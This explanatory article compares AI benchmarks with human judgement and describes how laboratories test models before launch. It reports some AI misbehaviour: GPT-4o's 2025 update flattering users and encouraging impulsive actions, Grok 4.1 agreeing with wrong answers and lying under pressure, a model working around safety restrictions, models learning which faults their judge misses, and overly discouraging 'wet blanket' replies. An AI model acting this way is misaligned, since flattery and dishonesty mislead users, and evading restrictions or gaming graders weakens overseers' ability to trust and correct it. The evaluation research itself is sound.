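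Here, the experts were stricter than the test, although human raters are usually criticised for missing errors that a test would catch. A maintainer reads the whole change, knows the project and will have to work with the code for years, whereas an arena voter may glance at a function and never use it.

The benchmark was also misleading about progress between models. Claude 4 Opus passed the tests on 60 of the 95 problems, up from 51 for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, but maintainers accepted hardly any more of its work because many of the additional passing solutions were poorly written. Claude 4.5 Sonnet passed on only three more problems than Claude 4 Opus, but its code was noticeably better.

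These results probably make the models look less useful than they were. Each model had one attempt, with no chance to respond to the reviewer, and METR thinks better instructions could fix many of the problems. The newest model in the study dates from 2025. Maintainers also disagree with earlier decisions about human code, as the 68% shows, so a rejection doesn't always mean the code was bad.

Tests can also be too strict. OpenAI points out that developers write a project's tests to check one fix, so the tests may reject another that works equally well. METR had maintainers review some changes that had failed the tests, and found valid work on only one of 27 problems. METR suspects that high scores on other work-based benchmarks, such as versions of GDPval, also overstate how useful models are.

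### Developers who felt faster

METR had earlier tested whether AI saved experienced developers time. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, recruited 16 developers who had worked on their projects for an average of five years. The developers listed 246 real tasks, and the researchers randomly allowed or forbade AI on each one. Most developers used Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet through the code editor Cursor.

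The developers' tasks took 19% longer with AI than without it. Beforehand, they had expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still thought it had cut it by 20%.

Benchmarks wouldn't have predicted this either. The best models of the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own, and experts in economics and machine learning expected AI to cut the developers' time by almost 40%.

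The trial is good evidence that people misjudge how much AI has helped them, but weaker evidence that they choose the wrong model. The developers had to estimate how long a task would have taken without AI, which is hard because they never saw that happen. An arena voter can see both of the answers being compared. Votes are still open to doubt, because the developers were wrong even after finishing the work, and a voter has read only one reply from each model.

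The 19% slowdown is also out of date. A February update from METR (2026) described a second trial, which began in August 2025 and covered 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. The ten developers who had also been in the first trial took 18% less time with AI (interval from 38% less to 9% more), while the new recruits took 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more).

METR thinks the true speed-up was probably larger than the trial measured. Some developers refused to take part because they didn't want to work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants held back tasks for the same reason. One avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. The trial therefore left out tasks on which AI would have saved the most time.

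Self-reports don't have this problem, but they may well be inflated. In a survey of 349 technical workers by METR (2026), the median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. Several questions about how much more value they produced gave median answers of 1.4 to 2 times. Speed and value can differ because people use AI for things they would otherwise have skipped, such as an interactive dashboard that once took too long to build. Seven people gave at least two value estimates of 10 times or more. METR could see the public work of two of them and judged that both were exaggerating.

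### Medical advice that didn't reach the patient

Outside programming, the clearest failure of benchmarks comes from medicine. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of everyday medical problems. Participants had to say what care they needed, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions they had considered. The researchers randomly assigned each person to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or whatever they would normally use at home, usually a search engine or a trusted health website.

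Working alone from the full description, the models named at least one relevant condition 94.9% of the time and chose the right care 56.3% of the time. People using the same models named a relevant condition less than 34.5% of the time and chose the right care less than 44.2% of the time. They were no better than the control group at choosing care, and worse at identifying conditions.

| | GPT-4o | Llama 3 | Command R+ |
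|---|---|---|---|
| Model alone names a relevant condition | 94.7% | 99.2% | 90.8% |
| Model mentions one while talking to the user | 65.7% | 67.0% | 73.2% |
| Average number of relevant conditions in the user's answer | 0.42 to 0.54 | 0.39 to 0.50 | 0.34 to 0.43 |

The models rank in a different order in each row of the table, though many of the differences are small enough to be due to chance. The control group's average in the last row was 0.55 to 0.67.

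Part of the loss happened because users didn't give the models enough information. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read, the user's first message left out something important. More was lost after the models replied. The models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most half that share of users included one in their answer. The models typically suggested about two conditions, only a third of them relevant, and users were barely better than chance at picking out the relevant ones.

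A more knowledgeable model helps very little when users lose information while working with it. If they kept losing information at the same rate, increasing the model's accuracy when working alone from 95% to 100% would raise users' success only from about 34.5% to 36%. A model that asked better questions could help far more.

Bean and colleagues also tested the models on 236 multiple-choice questions about the same conditions from MedQA, a benchmark based on medical licensing exams. These scores had little relation to how well people did. In several cases, a model scored above 80% on a topic while fewer than 20% of its users got the corresponding scenario right. Simulations in which a language model played the patient were also a poor guide to people's results. The simulated patients identified relevant conditions 60.7% of the time, and they did well on different scenarios than people did.

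The comparison may exaggerate the gap a little. Naming any one relevant condition counted as a success, and people named only 1.33 conditions on average, so a model that listed more had a better chance of success. The study also used invented cases and models from 2024, and it didn't test preference votes. It compared only three models, too few to show whether MedQA would rank a larger group correctly.

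### Fable 5 and the models it replaced

A US export control directive created an unusual test of whether a higher benchmark score leads to more finished work. It cut off access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days, starting three days after Anthropic released the model in June 2026. Most of its users switched to Claude Opus 4.8, which had scored 69.2% on SWE-Bench Pro, a difficult coding benchmark, compared with 80.0% for Fable 5.

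Hua (2026), in *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done*, followed 297 of these users on GitHub, where developers share code. To account for other changes over those weeks, Hua compared them with 8,908 developers who had used Opus 4.8 but never Fable 5. The share of proposed changes that were added to the project within a week was 1.4 percentage points higher with Fable 5 (interval −1.4 to +4.3). Across five ordinary upgrades between Claude models, the share changed by −0.9 points (interval −1.9 to +0.2).

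The study's title is stronger than this measure can support. Before Fable 5 came out, about 93% of changes by developers who later used it were already being accepted, which left little room for improvement. In a sample of 2,019 changes, developers had approved 95% of the accepted ones themselves, so acceptance shows only that the developer was satisfied. Hua also counted the accepted changes developers produced per week, which rose by 2.4% after an upgrade. The interval ran from −4.9% to +10.2%, so a useful gain is still possible.

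Hua's explanation is that developers mostly give AI tasks that the older model could already do. This fits the users' behaviour, since they named Fable 5 in 82% of their changes before the suspension but only 27% after it ended, although cost or usage limits may also have discouraged them from using it.

On a harder task, a stronger model made a large difference. METR's pilot study, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), randomly assigned people either Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6 and gave them eight hours to make a program for training models run faster. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A program's running time leaves more room for improvement than a share of accepted changes that is already near 100%.

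Arena votes barely reflected this difference, since the two models were practically tied on the text leaderboard in early September 2026. Fable 5's 11-point benchmark lead over Opus 4.8, a newer model than Opus 4.6, was a much better indicator. This is only one task and one pair of models, and the text leaderboard covers every kind of request, so it isn't a fair test of votes on programming. Together with Hua's result, though, it suggests that benchmarks are more informative about hard problems, while a near-tie in the votes may accurately describe how models compare on everyday ones.

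Over longer periods, progress in models seems to help with ordinary office work. In *Scaling Laws for Economic Productivity*, Merali (2025) tested models on consulting, data analysis and management tasks, and found that each year of progress cut the time people needed by about 8%. But Merali set the tasks, so the experiment doesn't show whether people finish more of the work they choose for themselves.

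### From faster work to finished products

Even when a tool really saves one person time, it may not lead to more finished work. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million records of work at 718 companies that adopted AI coding tools at different times. The tools made people more productive at writing code, but the companies' software output didn't rise to match. With AI agents, reviewers took longer, left more comments and sent more code back for changes, which offset some of the time saved in writing it.

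MIT Sloan's *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026) describes a similar result from another study, in which AI raised coding activity by up to 180% but software releases by only 30%. Votes on single answers and tests that stop once the code runs can't measure this kind of bottleneck.

A more direct test of usefulness is to grade models on an organisation's own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave models tasks that staff at Epoch AI regularly do, including graphic design and planning research projects, and marked the results by the standards they use for colleagues. The best two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models, including their successors, and none met the standard for an employee. Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2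 Astra had the highest scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index, but leading an index only shows that a model did better than others, and it may still not be good enough for the job.

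## How do laboratories combine human and automated grading?

Laboratories usually grade a model automatically while they are training it, then ask people to judge the few versions they might release. Automated grading is fast enough to repeat thousands of times, while people can notice problems that nobody has written a test for. Laboratories publish little about how they decide which result to trust when the two disagree.

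### From training to monitoring

The procedures that laboratories describe differ in detail, but they roughly follow this sequence:

| Stage | Who or what grades | Main purpose | Cost per judgement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tests during training | Answer keys, test suites, reward models | Steer training and catch lost abilities | Very low |
| Comparing candidates | Model judges | Rank versions on open-ended answers | Low |
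| Testing finalists | Paid raters and experts | Find problems the tests missed | High |
| Live A/B test | A small share of users | See whether real users like the model | Low, but users bear the risk |
| Monitoring | Automatic checks, user feedback, staff | Catch rare or unexpected problems | Low, but the volume is huge |

Grading during training also changes the model. According to xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), a language model judges how serious any undesirable behaviour is, and training lowers the reward to match. A model trained this way may learn which faults its judge misses, so a good score from the same judge later is weak evidence that the model behaves well.

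It helps if different people design the later tests. Google DeepMind's *Imagen 4 Model Card*, which covers an image generator, describes safety tests run during development and separate tests run by specialist teams outside the development team. The company also used red teaming (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and an internal council reviews models before launch.

Crowd workers or a laboratory's own experts can test the finalists. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, says the company finds crowd workers through outside platforms. They choose between answers, evaluate safety and try to provoke bad behaviour. At OpenAI, experienced staff spend a lot of time talking to each new model, which *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) calls "vibe checks". If a model passes, OpenAI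 gives it to a small number of users in an A/B test and looks at their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, side-by-side preferences and usage.

Monitoring is necessary because some problems are too rare for a test to find. Anthropic monitored use of Mythos 5.1 inside the company and found the model working around safety restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the outputs it checked. At that rate, a test of 1,000 tasks would have less than a 10% chance of including at least one case. Monitoring can also show where a known problem is worst. Willison quotes an Anthropic study of real conversations that found sycophancy in 38% of those about spirituality and 25% of those about relationships, much more than in other areas.

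Automated testing is no longer always cheap, because long tasks are expensive to run. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* reports that running the model costs $26.54 and takes 44 minutes for each task in the company's index. A human comparison costs more, because the model has to do the task before anyone can judge the result.

### What the newest cards report

Developers describe their tests of a model in a system card or model card. The newest cards contain many benchmark and safety results but very little about human preferences.

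Anthropic's card for Fable 5.1 is more than 200 pages long and includes benchmark results for coding, mathematics, office work and healthcare, as well as an automated audit of the model's behaviour. People took part in some of the tests of chemical and biological risk, and outside evaluators, including METR, also contributed. The table of contents lists no results from crowd workers' preference judgements, although Anthropic uses those judgements to improve its models.

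The introduction to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that testers found the new models communicated more clearly than earlier ones, but it gives no win rate or number of testers for this human judgement. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it published comments from customers who had run their own tests, alongside the results of its automated alignment assessment.

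OpenAI's main safety measure for GPT-5.6 was whether the model avoided content that OpenAI's policies forbid. OpenAI ran these tests without the safeguards used in its products, so the scores reflect the model alone rather than what users would see. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) includes tests of whether the model's good behaviour carries over to new situations. Six days after publishing the card, OpenAI added a warning that finding no failures in these tests doesn't establish that the model is reliable elsewhere.

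OpenAI now also publishes safety scores for smaller updates. *GPT-5.6 August Updates* gives separate figures for the May and June versions of GPT-5.5 Instant. But the company changes its graders, policies and test questions over time, and warns against comparing these scores with those in older cards.

Google discloses less. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.7 Flash* refers readers to the previous model's card for its evaluation approach and states that its listed safety results come from automated evaluations, not from human evaluation or red teaming.

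xAI's *Model Card* for Grok 4.6 (2026) covers 39 evaluations, many run by outside companies, but none tests users' preferences. xAI says it chose its office-work benchmarks partly because higher scores match users' experience of the models, but it gives no figures to support this.

### GDPval: professionals as judges

OpenAI built GDPval to test models on work that people are paid to do. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025, *GDPval*) collected its 1,320 tasks from professionals in 44 occupations, who averaged 14 years' experience. A task might be to produce a legal memo, a spreadsheet or an engineering design. The tasks take a professional about seven hours on average.

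Experts in the relevant occupation grade a model by reading the request and ranking two or more unlabelled pieces of work. In the main results, one of the pieces was written by a professional. The comparison is not perfectly blind, because models have recognisable habits. For example, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name.

Reviewing a model's work took 109 minutes on average, worth $86 at typical wages for the occupation. The researchers ran each model three times on 220 tasks and had three experts grade each result, which makes 1,980 comparisons per model. If each took that long, grading one model would cost about $170,000. Few laboratories would want to pay this for every version they train.

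The researchers therefore trained an automated grader, based on GPT-5, to make the same comparisons. They scored each verdict as 1 if the model's work won, 0.5 for a tie and 0 if it lost. Agreement between two verdicts is 1 minus the difference between their scores, so a win and a tie have an agreement of 0.5. Average agreement was 65.7% between the grader and a human expert, and 70.8% between two experts.

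The grader is somewhat further behind the experts than the 5-point gap suggests, because random guessing would give 50% agreement on this measure. The grader therefore achieved about three quarters of the experts' improvement over chance. Agreement is also easier when the model is weak. GPT-4o's work beat the professional's in only 12.5% of comparisons, so a grader that always chose the professional would have been right most of the time.

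The grader agreed with experts less when it judged OpenAI's stronger models, the ones OpenAI most needs to grade. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favour their own answers. They also excluded 12 of the 220 tasks because the grader couldn't assess them reliably, for example because it had no internet access. They don't consider the grader a full substitute for human experts, and still recommend using experts.

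In the 2025 results, experts rated Claude Opus 4.1's work as good as or better than the professional's in 47.6% of comparisons, the highest share of any model. It was particularly good at layout and visual design, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions and calculating correctly. Experts' preferences therefore partly reflect appearance, even in professional work. When the researchers told GPT-5 to check its files carefully, mainly for formatting errors, its win rate rose by 5 percentage points.

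A win rate also treats every loss as equally bad. Other experts re-examined the tasks GPT-5 had lost and rated about 29% of its work as bad or catastrophic, including about 3% as catastrophic. They thought 23% was better than the professional's work, and most of the rest was usable but weaker. A company deciding whether to use the model would care much more about the catastrophic 3% than about the usable work that lost.

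More recent results come from GDPval-AA v2, a version run by Artificial Analysis. xAI's August 2026 card for Grok 4.6 gives these ratings:

| Model | Rating |
|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 1849 |
| Grok 4.6 | 1753 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1741 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 1728 |
| Kimi K3 | 1682 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1490 |

The ratings come from pairwise comparisons of quality, but xAI doesn't state whether people or a model made the comparisons. If the ratings use the usual Elo-style scale, Opus 5 would win about 63% of comparisons with Grok 4.6. Unlike the original percentages, the ratings can't show how often a model's work is as good as a professional's.

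### HealthBench: physicians write the rubric

In HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, physicians write a rubric for each health conversation, and a language model checks which criteria an answer meets. The physicians write the rubrics only once, and a laboratory can then use them to grade any number of models.

For example, a parent might ask what to do about a two-month-old baby with a fever. A rubric could give 10 points for telling the parent to get urgent medical care and 5 for explaining how to take the baby's temperature, and subtract 8 for recommending aspirin. An answer that recommends both urgent care and aspirin gets 2 of the 15 available points, or 13%. The physicians have already accounted for aspirin's danger to babies in the rubric, so the judge can apply the penalty without that knowledge.

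The judge can still grade an answer incorrectly, so OpenAI had physicians decide whether answers met the same kinds of criteria and compared their decisions with the judge's. High agreement in such a test doesn't guarantee an accurate score. Suppose a model meets 60% of its criteria, and the judge marks 5% of the met criteria as unmet and 15% of the unmet criteria as met. The judge is right 91% of the time but scores the model at 63%. With the same error rates, a second model that meets 50% of its criteria scores 55%, so the gap between the models shrinks from 10 points to 8, but their order stays the same.

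The models' ranking could change if the judge were more lenient with one model's writing style. Rubrics also measure only the answer, and Bean and colleagues found that people may fail to act on good medical advice.

Anthropic also uses HealthBench. A comment in the Hacker News thread on the system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 lists Mythos 5's scores as 62.7% on HealthBench and 66.0% on a related test, HealthBench Professional.

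### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, 500 million people a week were using ChatGPT at the time.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

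As an invented example of how this can happen, suppose an honest answer gets 8 points from the main signal and 5 from signals based on what users like, while a flattering answer gets 6 and 9. If one change makes the user signals 12% of the total reward, the honest answer wins by 7.6 to 6.4, so testing any one change alone would not reveal a problem. If three such changes raise that share to 36%, the flattering answer wins by 7.1 to 6.9.

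OpenAI's automated evaluations of the combined update generally looked good, and users in the A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, though they hadn't been told to look for sycophancy, and some were more concerned about the model's tone and style. None of the tests that OpenAI required before launch measured sycophancy. OpenAI had to weigh the testers' unease against the positive results, and it chose to launch the update.

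A larger A/B test probably wouldn't have helped, because the extra users would probably have liked the flattery too. The test could have caught the problem only by measuring something besides approval.

Outside accounts differ on how obvious the mistake was. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* stresses that OpenAI released the update despite problems it had recognised, even though sycophancy violated its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. Interconnects, a newsletter on AI research, is more sympathetic, noting that odd behaviour is common during development and hard to pin down, and that OpenAI had to weigh the testers' doubts alongside something like hundreds of other signals. Both points are fair, but OpenAI could have delayed the update while someone worked out what was bothering the testers.

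On Sunday 27 April, OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm, and the next day it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. It then announced several changes to its procedure:

- Problems with behaviour, such as deception or unreliability, can now block a launch, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B results look good.
- Sycophancy tests are part of the review before launch.
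- Hands-on testing counts for more in the final decision.
- Some updates may first go to volunteers who want to give direct feedback.
- OpenAI announces even small updates and explains their known limitations.

In early A/B tests of GPT-5, sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users, according to preliminary figures in Wizwand's *Sycophancy Evaluation on Early A/B tests Online prevalence*, an entry on a site that tracks benchmark results. OpenAI was therefore using live tests to look for the problem that its earlier tests had missed.

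### Grok 4.1: a preference test on live traffic

xAI gave an unusually specific result from a live preference test when it launched Grok 4.1 in November 2025. For two weeks, it quietly gave early versions of the model to a growing share of its users and ran blind comparisons with the existing model. xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025) reports that users preferred the new model 64.78% of the time, equivalent to a lead of about 106 rating points.

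This kind of test uses questions from a product's own customers, which makes it more relevant to xAI than a public arena. But xAI didn't publish the number of votes, so the two decimal places mean little. It also didn't explain how it counted ties, or how closely the early versions matched the final one.

xAI combined the result with several other measures:

- In Arena's text ranking, the version that reasons before answering came first with 1483 points, and the faster version came second with 1465. Grok 4 had been 33rd.
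- On EQ-Bench3, a test of emotional intelligence, Claude Sonnet 3.7 judged the model's replies in 45 role-play scenarios.
- A similar test of creative writing used 32 prompts, with three attempts at each.
- To measure factual errors, xAI checked individual claims in answers to a sample of real users' questions, and also used a public set of 500 questions about people's lives. It reported fewer errors than with Grok 4 Fast.

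xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day as the announcement, reported less flattering results. xAI tested sycophancy by asking factual questions and suggesting a wrong answer. Grok 4 was sycophantic 7% of the time, compared with 19% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 23% without. The rate of lying under pressure also rose, from 43% for Grok 4 to 49% for Grok 4.1 with reasoning and 46% without. The announcement links to the card but mentions neither increase.

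These results show that a model can become more popular and more sycophantic at the same time, so a laboratory needs to measure both. They don't show that users preferred Grok 4.1 because it was more sycophantic. Most users' questions don't include a wrong answer for the model to agree with, and the preference for agreement in arena votes is fairly weak. xAI had also trained the model for style and personality, using other models as graders, and this may have won more votes.

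Measuring sycophancy alone can also mislead, because a model can avoid it by being needlessly negative. Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 was markedly less sycophantic but gave slightly more "wet blanket" replies, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising.

### Arena's measures for agents

Votes are less practical for agents than for chat. An agent may work for an hour and produce a dozen files, and few users want to read two sets before choosing one. Arena's agent rankings therefore add evidence from the session. If a user downloads the finished file, the agent probably completed the task, while retries and complaints suggest that it didn't. The rankings also use failed commands to calculate an error rate.

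Each measure can be misleading. A command may fail only because a website was down, so Arena uses a model judge to assign fault. Some failures are part of good work, since programmers often run a test they expect to fail before fixing a bug. A download doesn't prove success, because the user may open the file and find it useless.

The definition of "steerability", a measure that Arena rewrote in September 2026, can change which agent scores higher. Suppose agent A makes a mistake in 10 of 100 sessions and fixes 8 of them when the user complains, while agent B makes a mistake in 40 of 100 and fixes 36. B scores higher if the measure is the share of mistakes fixed (90% to 80%), but A scores higher if it also includes sessions that went right the first time (98% to 96%).

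### When the signals disagree

When evaluation results conflict, a laboratory has three main options. It can set a threshold that a model must meet, let experts veto a launch, or combine the results into a weighted score. Grok 4.1's published results illustrate how the choice of rule could change a decision, though xAI hasn't said what rule it used.

Under a rule that sycophancy must stay below 10%, both versions of Grok 4.1 would fail, however much users liked them. A laboratory might instead use a weighted score, adding a point for each percentage point of preference above 50%, subtracting one for each point of increase in sycophancy, and passing models that score above zero. Assuming that the 64.78% preference applies to both versions, the reasoning version would pass with 14.8 − 12 = 2.8, and the faster version would fail with 14.8 − 16 = −1.2. If sycophancy counted half as much, both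 would pass, with scores of 8.8 and 6.8.

Thresholds are best for serious harms, because a high human preference score can't make up for failing one. They are also harder to change unnoticed when a launch is due. But they cover only what someone has thought to measure, and using many of them makes false alarms likely. If each of 100 independent tests wrongly fails a good model 5% of the time, the model has about a 99% chance of failing at least one.

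Laboratories still need human judgement when they use thresholds. Anthropic has published thresholds for catastrophic risks. In a test of running influence campaigns, a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards scored within the range for one of Anthropic's thresholds for harmful manipulation. Anthropic called the result inconclusive because the test had become so easy that it no longer distinguished between models, and because its targets were simulated people. Those may be good reasons, but people had to decide whether to believe the test.

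An expert veto can catch problems that no test covers, and OpenAI's new procedure allows something close to such a veto. But experts often have doubts about models that turn out to be fine. Suppose 5% of updates have a serious hidden flaw, and testers object to 80% of the flawed updates and 20% of the sound ones. Out of 1,000 updates, they would object to 40 flawed ones and 190 sound ones, so only 17% of their objections would be right.

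Testers' unease about an update is a good reason to investigate it, but not to cancel it. With GPT-4o, it could have prompted a sycophancy test using the method that Sharma and colleagues published in 2023 and xAI later used for Grok 4.1. That test might still have missed part of the problem, because it measures agreement with factual errors, and the GPT-4o update also encouraged anger and impulsive decisions.

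Weighted scores make the most sense for trade-offs between ordinary qualities, such as speed and detail, where a gain in one can make up for a loss in another. For serious harms, they are risky because a large gain in popularity can hide a dangerous change. The reward signals used to train GPT-4o were also weighted and combined, and the update went wrong when their balance shifted.

### How much is public

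GDPval is the most open of these examples. OpenAI released the prompts and reference files for 220 of GDPval's 1,320 tasks and gave the public access to its automated grader, so outsiders can repeat much of the automated testing, although few could afford the expert comparisons.

Laboratories publish much less about live tests and launch decisions. OpenAI explained in detail why it launched the GPT-4o update, but didn't publish the A/B results, the number of testers who had doubts or the weights of the reward signals. xAI published a win rate without a vote count. Outsiders therefore can't check these companies' claims about what their users prefer, and have to rely mainly on public arenas, whose users and prompts may be quite different.
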